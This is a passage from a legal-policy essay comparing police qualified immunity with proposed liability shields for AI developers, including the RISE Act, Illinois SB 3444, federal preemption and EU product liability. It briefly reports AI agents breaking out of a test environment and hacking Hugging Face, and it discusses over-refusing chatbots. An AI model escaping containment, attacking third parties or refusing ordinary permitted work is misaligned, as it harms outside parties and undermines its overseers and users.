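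Schwartz (2022), in *Backdoor Municipal Immunity*, objects that this gives cities the protection that *Owen* denied them. The judges' reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the legal question is new, since a city can hardly teach a rule that no court has announced. It is much less persuasive in Euclid, where the department could see that its officers kept pulling people out of cars without instruction, and did not need a ruling about an officer in the passenger seat to know that this was dangerous.

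Schwartz counted four federal circuits that followed this approach, two that rejected it and two that had gone both ways. The law has shifted a little since then. In *Hershey v. City of Bossier City* (FindLaw), decided in 2025 by one of the four, two of three judges revived a claim that the city had failed to train its police officers about a man's right to hand out leaflets, although the officers kept their immunity.

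A victim can also win a judgment against the officer and collect nothing. Four women sued a Houston officer who had raped them and was serving two life sentences. He did not defend the case, and the judge ordered him to pay them $3.6 million. The women are unlikely to receive any of it, because the city refused to indemnify him and the judge had dismissed the *Monell* claim against the city. Other victims may have a claim under state law, since most states allow ordinary tort suits against officers and many make the city liable too. But these remedies vary by state, and Section 1983 was supposed to help people whose states did not protect them.

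### What the states enacted

Because Section 1983 is a federal law, a state can't remove the defence from it, but can create a separate right to sue for violations of the state's constitution and exclude the defence from those suits. Colorado did this in 2020, after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, and New Mexico followed in 2021.

Under Colorado General Assembly's *SB20-217*, the victim sues the officer, who can't plead qualified immunity, and the employer must indemnify the officer. But if the employer decides that the officer did not act on a good-faith and reasonable belief that the action was lawful, the officer personally owes 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. That is $15,000 on a judgment of $300,000, and $25,000 on any judgment of $500,000 or more. If the officer can't pay, the employer or its insurer does. Such findings are probably rare, because the employer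 saves at most $25,000 and has to accuse its own officer of bad faith.

Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil action for deprivation of rights* (2020), the state's usual limits on damages don't apply, and an officer who fails to intervene can also be liable. The law originally covered only officers who worked for local governments, but it no longer has that restriction.

The *New Mexico Civil Rights Act*, by contrast, lets a victim sue only the public body, which is liable for whatever its people do within the scope of its authority. Neither the body nor the individual can claim qualified immunity, and the body pays the judgment and all the legal costs. The act covers schools, universities and most other public bodies as well as police, but it preserves the immunity of judges and legislators. It limits recovery to $2 million per claimant for each occurrence, including the claimant's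 legal fees, and the limit rises every year with the cost of living. It applies only to conduct from 1 July 2021 onwards.

Connecticut passed a weaker law in 2020. Officers there are still immune if they had an "objectively good faith belief" that their conduct was lawful, according to Police1, a news site for police. *Analysis of Qualified Immunity Legislation* (White, 2022) compares the three laws for Vermont's legislators.

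| | Colorado | New Mexico | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim sues | The officer | The public body | The officer |
| Who normally pays | The employer | The public body | The employer |
| When the officer pays | No good-faith, reasonable belief that the act was lawful; at most $25,000 | Never | A malicious, wanton or wilful act |
| If the officer can't pay | The employer or insurer pays | Does not arise | The victim goes unpaid |

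The District of Columbia removed the defence in local suits in 2021, at first temporarily. The Institute for Justice's *Qualified Immunity State Reforms* lists Colorado, New Mexico, Montana and Nevada as the four states that bar police from using it in state court.

### Claims, payouts and premiums

Opponents of these laws predicted a flood of lawsuits, and insurers prepared for one. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that at least one New Mexico sheriff's department could not get private cover as the act took effect. Within a year, the cost of reinsurance for the state's towns and cities rose from $1.1 million to $1.8 million, and the counties' reinsurer excluded claims under the act, according to The Santa Fe New Mexican's *Civil Rights Act leading to higher insurance premiums, officials say*. Insurers reacted before they had much experience of actual claims, so these changes reflect what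 they feared. A county still has to pay a higher premium whether or not that fear is justified.

In *Watching the Sky Not Fall*, Reinert, Schwartz and James Pfander later used public records requests to compare police agencies in Colorado and New Mexico, before and after the reforms, with agencies in Utah and Washington, which made no similar changes. They found no significant increase in lawsuits, payouts, insurance premiums or staff turnover linked to the reforms.

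The comparison states are the study's main strength, because they help to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. But two of the three authors are prominent critics of the doctrine, and they call their own results preliminary. Payouts vary widely from year to year, since one death can cost more than dozens of wrongful arrests, so a real increase could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Claims can also arrive years later, since a person injured on the first day of New Mexico's act had three years to sue. In Colorado, the same law that removed the defence also banned chokeholds and required body cameras, according to The Colorado Sun's *Can police officers be sued in Colorado* (2026). Cameras might prevent some violations and help victims prove others, so even a perfect count of lawsuits would not isolate the effect of removing immunity.

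More recent figures from New Mexico, by contrast, show counties' costs rising. Most counties there insure each other through a shared pool. *Counties raise alarm over Civil Rights Act costs; lawyers defend it* (Bates, 2026) reports that the pool had paid about $30 million in settlements and legal costs under the act. The counties' contributions for law enforcement cover rose from $16.6 million in 2020 to $34.4 million in 2026. The number of claims stayed steady while the cost per claim rose.

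The pool has no comparison group, and its total is partly an estimate because most settlements resolve state and federal claims together. The pool estimated the federal part at about $10 million and deducted it. Laura Ives, a civil rights lawyer who supported the act, wants to see how the pool calculated this. She also suggests that a rise in deaths at Albuquerque's jail may explain the higher costs. That fits poorly with the *2025 NMCIA Annual Report* (2025), in which New Mexico Counties, the association that runs the pool, recorded a decline in detention-related claims and a sharp rise in expensive claims against sheriffs. The $30 million averages about $6 million a year, but contributions rose by nearly $18 million, if both contribution figures are annual. Part of the gap may be money set aside for future claims, but the payments so far don't account for the whole increase.

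If the act did raise costs, the loss of immunity may not be the reason. Removing a defence should bring in claims that lawyers used to refuse, yet the number of claims hardly changed. The association itself blames the higher damages cap and the legal fees that winners can recover in state court. New Mexico's older tort statute limits damages to $750,000, while the new act's cap began at $2 million. Because the state raised the cap and abolished immunity at the same time, its experience is better evidence about the combined changes than about removing the defence.

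Other public bodies can't supply the missing data. The state's General Services Department told Bates that its computer system does not separate state from federal civil rights claims.

### Recruitment and resignations

Police bodies put more weight on staffing. In Law Officer's *Colorado police reform bill has sent officers to the exits*, Judy Lutkin, then president of a police union in Aurora, said officers were trying to arrange insurance to avoid "losing their houses when they're acting in good faith". Colorado's law does not expose them to that, because an officer who acts in good faith and on a reasonable belief owes nothing, and any other officer owes at most $25,000. But Lutkin was considering retirement because of this fear, and a city loses an experienced officer even if the fear is mistaken. The Marshall Project's *Colorado Tries New Way to Punish Rogue Cops* (2020) reported that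 at least one insurer was planning to offer cover for the personal payments, which would reduce both the fear and whatever deterrence the payments provide.

In New Mexico, the organisation that represents towns and cities called the act a "complete disaster" for recruiting police, The Durango Herald reported. But in its presentation, the organisation listed "actual or perceived risks" of liability as only one possible factor, alongside low morale, wider duties and gaps in pay. Since nobody can sue an individual officer under the act, any fear of personal loss comes from misunderstanding the law or from other kinds of suit.

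Averett (2023), in *An Unqualified Defense of Qualified Immunity*, argues that the immunity should be strengthened because police staffing is collapsing across the country. If the collapse is national, two states' laws can't have caused it. Averett could still reasonably argue that a shortage is a bad time to make the job less attractive. Of these sources, only the four-state study compares turnover with that in states that kept the defence, and it found no significant difference.

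### When the organisation must answer

Low costs also pose a problem for reformers. A report required by Connecticut's legislature found that the state's law would probably have little effect on municipal insurance. Campaigners took this as proof that the fears were baseless. Reason's *A New Report Casts Doubt on Both Fears and Hopes* also concluded that if insurance costs barely change, governments have little new financial reason to treat people better. The same applies to the four-state study. Opponents on New Mexico's civil rights commission had warned in their *Civil Rights Commission Minority Report* (2020) that the act would not make individual officers more accountable, because taxpayers would pay. Supporters of the act, such as Howard and Duhigg, answer that governments can reduce the cost through better hiring, training and supervision, which a county controls and an individual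 deputy does not.

New Mexico's act protects officers more than qualified immunity would, because victims cannot sue them under it even if they broke clearly established law. But victims can sue the officers' government employer, which is liable for what its officers did and has money to pay. Shielding individuals therefore matters much less than it does under Section 1983, where the city has strong protection of its own. Companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees do, as government employers are under New Mexico's act. A law that shielded an AI developer itself would therefore remove the defendant whose liability makes individual immunity tolerable.

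New Mexico may weaken its act. The counties hope the legislature will amend it in 2027, partly because the rising cap, now $2.5 million, exceeds the $2 million that their pool generally covers. Bates reports that Senator George Muñoz plans to reintroduce a bill that would lower the cap and give a public body immunity if it believed in good faith that the conduct was lawful. If that defence defeated a victim's claim, the victim could not sue anyone else under the act.

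## What AI companies can be sued for now, and the shields proposed for them

No federal statute gives AI developers or deployers a general immunity from damages. Someone injured by an AI system can sue under the same tort rules that apply to carmakers and drug firms, but it is uncertain how those rules apply to AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that even when there are clear victims, few precedents settle who pays for the damage when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, goes rogue. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

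### What courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is still the best-known ruling. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024, following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided fault and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

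The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the next family to sue a chatbot company for negligence won't need a precedent.

The judge in *Garcia* distinguished a chatbot's features from its words, and courts had made similar distinctions before. In 1991 two mushroom hunters sued the publisher of an encyclopaedia they had relied on after they ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be a product too. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles both the book and the charts. If a court treats it as a book, a poisoned user has to prove negligence, and it is hard to show what a careful developer would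 have done.

Section 230, the shield for website owners, might give chatbot companies a defence. It covers only information supplied by "another information content provider", and anyone who creates or develops information, even in part, counts as a provider of it. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the company behind it looks like a creator. Justice Gorsuch suggested this during oral argument in 2023, but his remark isn't binding. The defence is more plausible when a system mostly repeats somebody else's text, such as when a search assistant quotes a defamatory web page. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's suit, so her ruling didn't settle whether the law protects chatbot companies.

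AI companies also win cases under ordinary liability law. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that the journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot made mistakes and had not believed the story, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and that he had lost nothing.

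Firms that only supply a system can face claims over how their customers use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against a maker of screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the agent of the employers who used the software to reject him.

### The RISE Act: errors in professional hands

Two bills would give developers immunity, one for errors in professional work and the other for catastrophes. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would shield a developer from damages for errors its product made while a licensed professional was using it to serve a client, such as a doctor checking a dose or a lawyer drafting a contract. The bill would not have protected Character.AI against Garcia, because no professional was using the product to serve her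 son.

The bill defines "developer" broadly to include any firm that trains or modifies a model or sells one under its own brand. A medical software company that puts its name on a language model rented from an AI lab would usually be called a deployer, but the bill would protect it as a developer. A hospital that adapts a model for its own doctors might also qualify if it publishes the required documents.

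The bill's definition of an error covers output that is false, misleading or incomplete "in a manner that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It also covers a product's failure at a task that the product "expressly or implicitly" claims to perform. Negligence law holds companies liable for foreseeable harm, so the bill would remove liability where a negligence claim is strongest. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the immunity may not apply, but a negligence claim would fail anyway. The patient would then benefit only if a court applied strict liability.

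To qualify for the immunity, a developer must publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them current. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the limitations. The model specification contains the developer's instructions to the model, including the system prompt (the text a model receives before the user's first question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.

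These demands are substantial, and much of the material would be useful to an injured patient's lawyer. But they only require disclosure, so a developer could describe a poor product accurately, sell it to doctors and keep the immunity, as long as selling it was not reckless.

A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly, which roughly means consciously ignoring a serious risk, or commits wilful misconduct. It can also lose the protection by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. For example, a developer that discovers on 1 March that its model misreads a common blood test could lose the protection if it hasn't updated its documents by 31 March.

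- A patient harmed on 20 March can't recover from the developer unless its silence was reckless, because the 30 days have not run out.
- A patient harmed on 5 April can recover, but only by proving that the missing update caused the harm. If the doctor never read the updates, that proof may fail.

The second deadline runs from when the developer discovers the failure, so it never starts for a firm that doesn't look for failures. Ramakrishnan expects the same problem with liability in general. The bill doesn't fix this, although a developer that deliberately avoided testing might have trouble denying recklessness.

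A patient who can't sue the developer can still sue the doctor for malpractice, and doctors usually carry insurance. The bill offers no other source of compensation. But the doctor is liable only if careless, and relying on a well-documented tool with a long record of being right may not be careless. In that case the patient gets no compensation from either the doctor or the developer, just as Luke Stewart's family lost against both the officer and the city.

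The immunity would bar state-law claims as well as federal ones, but not claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

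### Illinois SB 3444: catastrophes

The other bill, SB 3444, covers the largest harms. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), it would protect developers of frontier models, the most advanced and expensive models, from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Everyday injuries would stay under the ordinary rules. The threshold is strange because a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 99 people could be sued, but would be protected if it had injured one more.

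The developer has to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The legislature's summary of the bill does not list following the protocol as a condition. But if a developer ignored its own protocol, a plaintiff would have good evidence of recklessness.

SB 3444 would still protect developers from liability for negligence. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which carelessly left out the $2 million safety filter, caused a disaster that injured several hundred people. It would owe them nothing unless they could show that it had recognised the danger and ignored it.

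A developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A developer could therefore gain immunity in Illinois by accepting the European rules, even though those rules do not protect it from damages in Europe.

The victims could still sue whoever misused or deployed the model. But a person who used it to make a weapon will not have $1 billion, and a company that deployed it may not either. The summary mentions no fund or insurance that would pay in the developer's place, whereas under New Mexico's civil rights act the employer pays in the officer's place.

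OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies could expect to qualify for the protection, so Anthropic was arguing against a benefit to itself, though a developer that already spends heavily on precautions also has a commercial reason to want careless rivals to pay for their mistakes. Later in the year, critics attacked Anthropic over a federal draft bill it had circulated among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) complained that the draft might make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. That complaint concerns regulation, and a company can consistently resist regulation while accepting liability.

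Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and it went to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next, the same day. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and California and New York also have one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 3444 would have granted immunity to developers that met roughly the same duties. If a state already requires those duties, its legislature gets less in return for granting immunity.

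The two bills differ from qualified immunity in almost every part.

| | Qualified immunity | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Officials with discretion in their work | Firms that make, modify or brand an AI product | Developers of frontier models |
| For which harms | Violations of federal rights | Errors while a licensed professional serves a client | Critical harms |
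| On what conditions | None that the official must meet beforehand | Model card, specification and list of known failures | Safety protocol and transparency report |
| What forfeits it | Violating clearly established law | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm | Intent or recklessness |
| What the victim can do instead | Sue the city, if its policy or custom was to blame | Sue the professional for malpractice | Sue whoever misused or deployed the model |

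Neither bill depends on earlier court decisions, so the first person harmed by a new kind of failure would be no worse off than later victims. But both depend on whether the developer was reckless, and therefore on what it knew. A developer relying on either shield could therefore face the document requests and jury trials that *Harlow* was meant to spare officials, at least where the plaintiff can plausibly allege that someone inside the firm had seen the danger. The RISE Act also gives developers no special right to appeal before trial. Both shields offer broad protection against paying damages, but they would protect developers from being sued much less than qualified immunity protects officers.

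### Deployers, users and relief from regulators

A shield that protects only the developer leaves the deployer with more of the loss. Eastland expects developers and deployers to fight over this, since both influence what a model does.

A Texas law protects both developers and deployers, but only against the state. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for purposes such as inciting self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A defendant has a defence if someone else put its system to the prohibited use, if it found the violation through its own testing, or if it substantially followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. An injured person can still bring an ordinary tort claim, even against a business that has one of these defences.

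The same distinction matters for the advice of the White House's AI task force, which some headlines described as limiting liability. In November 2026 the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily and in good faith reported security weaknesses or attacks on their systems. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised this account from a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The task force thought existing security standards might be out of date now that attackers use AI. It also wanted clearer reporting rules and stronger protection for operators of critical infrastructure against punitive regulatory action.

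Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers hit by cyberattacks, such as banks and energy companies, could come forward "without fear of legal consequences". It separately discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents.

A presidential memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report weaknesses voluntarily and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported.

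Such a memo can change how agencies use their own powers, but only Congress or a state could abolish a bank customer's claim under state law. A bank that reports a breach might therefore avoid a federal penalty and still owe damages to its customers, who might use the report as evidence. Companies' lawyers will see that risk, so the relief may bring in fewer reports than the task force hopes.

An older statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, does address private suits. It protects companies from liability for sharing information about threats, but not for the breach itself. Reuters reported in November that the law would expire in December, while Stan writes that Congress had already let its protections lapse in January.

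AI developers may gain little from a safe harbour for voluntary reports, because the task force regards their reports as mandatory. Eastland reports that on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

### Preemption

Congress could shield AI companies by preempting state law, without using the word "immunity". A broad enough preemption clause would end most tort claims against all AI developers and deployers. It might protect them without conditions and regardless of their conduct. Injured people would then have only whatever federal remedy Congress provided.

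A few words can determine whether a clause reaches that far. In 2002 the Supreme Court considered a statute that barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety. A man had sued an engine maker for not fitting a propeller guard after his wife fell from a boat and the propeller killed her. The Court held unanimously that the clause did not bar his suit, because "law or regulation" most naturally meant statutes and regulations, not judge-made tort rules. In 2008 it held that a medical device statute displacing state "requirements" different from the federal ones did bar a patient's suit over a catheter that burst in his artery, because a tort duty of care is also a requirement. A federal law against state AI "requirements" might therefore end suits like Garcia's, while one against state AI "laws and regulations" might not.

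Congress has considered several versions of a shield. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

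Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating another bill in September. It would override state AI laws and give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. No text was public yet. The important detail for victims would be who can sue when a developer breaches the duty. If only a federal agency could, and the bill also displaced state tort claims, injured people would have no claim even though developers would have a stricter legal duty than they have now.

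By early December there were three serious House and Senate proposals on frontier AI, and none of them preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte co-led the original version but has not formally joined the new one. A bill that leaves strict state AI statutes in force presumably also allows ordinary tort claims.

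### Proposals for more liability

The Trump administration opposes most new AI rules but has refused to exempt developers from existing ones. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI labs. He accused them of warning that their technology might destroy humanity and then asking the government to take over responsibility, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent*).

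It is less clear that the laboratories had asked for immunity. In the days before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on companies to slow down and wanted government help in making safety standards binding, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Fortune that governments should put guardrails around the technology. Pringle describes neither as a request for immunity. Bessent may have treated a call for regulation as an attempt to share the blame. The two are related, because a company that meets a government standard can argue in court that it took reasonable care, but meeting a standard doesn't usually end a negligence claim.

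Bessent's position is also harder to apply than to state. He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm by AI agents. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face suffered no physical injury, so, like the defrauded customer in Ramakrishnan's example, it might have no negligence claim even if OpenAI was responsible in Bessent's sense.

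Two proposals address that gap. Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act in October to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties like Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, can't rely on a contract with the developer.

The SAFE AI Act is a broader bill that would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

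Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a developer that neither intended the harm nor caused it recklessly, whereas under the SAFE AI Act a lack of intent would not protect it. The effect of the SAFE AI Act depends largely on whether a developer could still defend itself by proving it took reasonable care. If so, the Act would mainly widen the duty of care in negligence to cover people like Hugging Face's managers; otherwise, the developer would be strictly liable, even for a breakout that no known precaution could have prevented.

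None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three serious frontier bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump could veto any bill they pass, although his own Treasury Secretary has made it awkward for him to argue that developers should not have to pay.

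### The European Union

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore remain under each EU country's own law.

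The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 and which applies to products placed on the market after that date. The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. A person who suffers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data can claim from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes the defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it if the claimant shows it is likely. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Walters if he had lost advertisers.

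Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles officials' argument that they lacked fair notice. In most cases they can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That knowledge includes research the manufacturer never read, so a published experiment that revealed the defect could defeat this defence, though it could not defeat an official's immunity.

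## Do the reasons for protecting officials apply to AI companies?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI company can claim qualified immunity. In at least three cases, however, it has decided whether other people outside government can, and each time the justices considered the purpose of the immunity. The purposes they identified provide a test for the claim that AI firms need similar protection. A firm that fails the test might still deserve some protection, because legislators can have reasons to limit a company's liability that never applied to police officers.

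### A cattle dispute, a prison and a city's lawyer

Bill Cole and Howard Wyatt were partners in a Mississippi cattle business until they fell out in 1986. State law let Cole claim disputed property by posting a bond and swearing that it was his, and the judge had no power to refuse. Cole posted $18,000, and the sheriff seized 24 head of cattle and a tractor from Wyatt. When a court later ordered Cole to return everything, he refused. Wyatt sued under Section 1983. A federal judge found the Mississippi law unconstitutional but gave qualified immunity to everyone involved, including Cole and his lawyer.

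In *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), the Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to the two private defendants. The majority wrote that the immunity existed to protect government, and so the public, "not to benefit its agents". Cole held no public office, so sparing him a trial would not make officials bolder or good candidates more willing to serve.

The Supreme Court's *Richardson et al. v. McKnight* (1997) was a closer case because the defendants, two prison guards, did the same work as state employees who could claim immunity. Ronnie Lee McKnight, a prisoner in Tennessee, said the guards had injured him with extremely tight restraints. They worked for a large private prison company, and the Court denied them immunity by a vote of 5 to 4. The majority noted that prisoners had successfully sued private contractors in the nineteenth century, then examined the modern reasons for immunity one by one.

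In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a private lawyer working for a city could claim qualified immunity. The city of Rialto, California, suspected that a firefighter on sick leave was doing building work at home, and it hired Steve Filarsky, a lawyer with 29 years' experience, to question him. When the firefighter said he had not yet used the insulation he had bought, Filarsky prepared an order, which the fire chief signed, telling him to produce it. An appeals court thought the order unconstitutional but gave the city's employees immunity because the law had not been clear. It refused Filarsky the same protection because he was not an employee, and the Supreme Court reversed that refusal.

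The justices explained the different results by each defendant's relation to the government. Filarsky had worked alongside public employees on the city's business, whereas the prison company ran an institution for profit with little supervision. *Filarsky* may have limits, since Justice Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion, noted by the law professor Sheldon Nahmod (2012), that not every private person working for government can necessarily claim the immunity. An AI developer that sells a chatbot to the public isn't doing the government's work, so on the Court's approach it has no better claim to immunity than Cole.

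### Timidity

The Court has said that the most important reason for the immunity is the fear that officials will be timid. A police officer sent to a fight has to do something. If she handles it well, the public benefits and her pay stays the same, but if she handles it badly, somebody may sue her. The justices fear that without immunity she will do too little.

The *Richardson* majority thought a private prison company was in a different position from a government department. Damages would raise the company's costs if its guards were too rough, and if they were too timid, the state could hire a competitor when the initial three-year contract ended. The company could also reward and punish its staff more freely.

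Most AI developers face constant competitive pressure. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions loses customers to one that answers them. But the majority's argument in *Richardson* depends on damages as well as competition, because damages discourage recklessness. A law that removed damages would weaken developers' reason to be careful while competition still pushed them to be bold. The majority's reasoning therefore counts against a shield for AI firms.

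Justice Scalia, writing for the dissenters, thought it fanciful to talk about a market when officials are the only buyers and pay with "other people's money". He expected governments to choose prison contractors mainly on price. Strict discipline brings lawsuits, which raise costs, so the most profitable contractor would have the most cautious guards. He therefore thought private guards needed immunity even more than public ones.

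This argument is fairly convincing about prisons, since prisoners can't go elsewhere. It fits AI companies less well when they have millions of customers who soon notice a useless product. But a version of it applies wherever a frank answer creates legal risk and earns the company nothing extra, as with a chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user harmed himself with the information, it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. AI developers can therefore be too timid, though because of lost revenue rather than a public duty.

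Some deployers are more like the police officer. A hospital has to treat the patients who arrive, and if it fears lawsuits, it may keep a slow method of deciding whom to see first even when an AI system would do better. Patients can also sue over the old method, so liability should favour whichever is safer if judges and juries treat familiar and unfamiliar risks alike, but they may not. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment by Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

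### Talent and distraction

Lawsuits might also keep able people out of public service. The *Richardson* majority answered that the prison company had to carry insurance and could pay its guards more for any extra risk. AI developers can usually buy insurance and raise pay too. Their engineers are also unlikely to be sued, because an injured person would rather sue the company, which has more money.

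Scalia replied that governments can insure and pay their guards too, and that insurance premiums rise with claims. He was right on both points, but neither helps AI companies. If public employers can protect their staff in the same ways, the recruitment argument is weak for everyone, which fits Schwartz's finding that cities almost always paid on behalf of their officers.

In *Filarsky*, the justices worried about lawyers "left holding the bag". If the city's employees had immunity and Filarsky did not, he alone would be liable for something they had done together, and the best lawyers might decline such work. A badly designed AI shield could create the same problem. Under the RISE Act, for example, a doctor could bear the whole cost of an error that the developer had contributed to. This is a reason to protect either both parties to a joint mistake or neither.

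Lawsuits can distract engineers at AI firms, who may have to search old messages and give sworn testimony. But the *Richardson* majority held that distraction alone can't justify immunity. Lawsuits distract people in every business, and even officials have to defend themselves when the law they allegedly broke was clear.

### Fair notice

Cole's best argument was that it would be unfair to hold him liable for relying on a state law that he did not write and that no court had yet struck down. The *Wyatt* majority acknowledged that fairness might favour some protection for people like him, but it held that qualified immunity did not exist for that purpose. It left open whether a private defendant could plead good faith instead.

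An AI developer has less reason than Cole to be surprised by liability, because negligence covers only foreseeable harm and the developer can test its model before release. But a developer that foresees a harm may still not know how much care is enough. For example, it may expect some users to ask its model for help with a cyberattack without knowing whether a jury will think two weeks of testing was adequate. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, points out that lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for software. Jurors also decide after the injury, when the danger may look more obvious than it was.

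One of Ball's suggestions would address this uncertainty by giving a safe harbour to developers that met best practices for security and risk, set by companies or a standards body. Other developers could still sell their products and rely on insurance. Qualified immunity requires the plaintiff to find precedent, whereas this rule would require the developer to show that it had followed a published standard. However, the protection would be only as good as the standards, and the companies seeking protection might write them.

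Small deployers have a better claim to fair notice than developers do. A florist who uses an AI agent to answer customers can't inspect the model, so she relies on something someone else made, much as Cole did. Negligence law already allows for this, because it doesn't expect a reasonable florist to run safety tests. She can also ask the developer for indemnification. Ball observes that cloud computing companies routinely promise this for low-risk uses, though he expects an AI company would offer a hospital less generous terms.

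### Who chooses the risk

A police officer enforces laws that other people wrote and earns nothing from taking a risk. An AI developer decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, and keeps the revenue. The developer can also include the expected cost of injuries in its prices, so that customers of a riskier product pay more.

It is less certain that developers can insure themselves. A system that only reads X-rays can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can't anticipate them all. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes the risk hard to insure, and notes that courts have refused, partly for the same reason, to hold the makers of sound components strictly liable for defective finished products. But when the law excuses the developer, the loss falls on injured people, who knew less about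 the model and usually have less money to absorb it.

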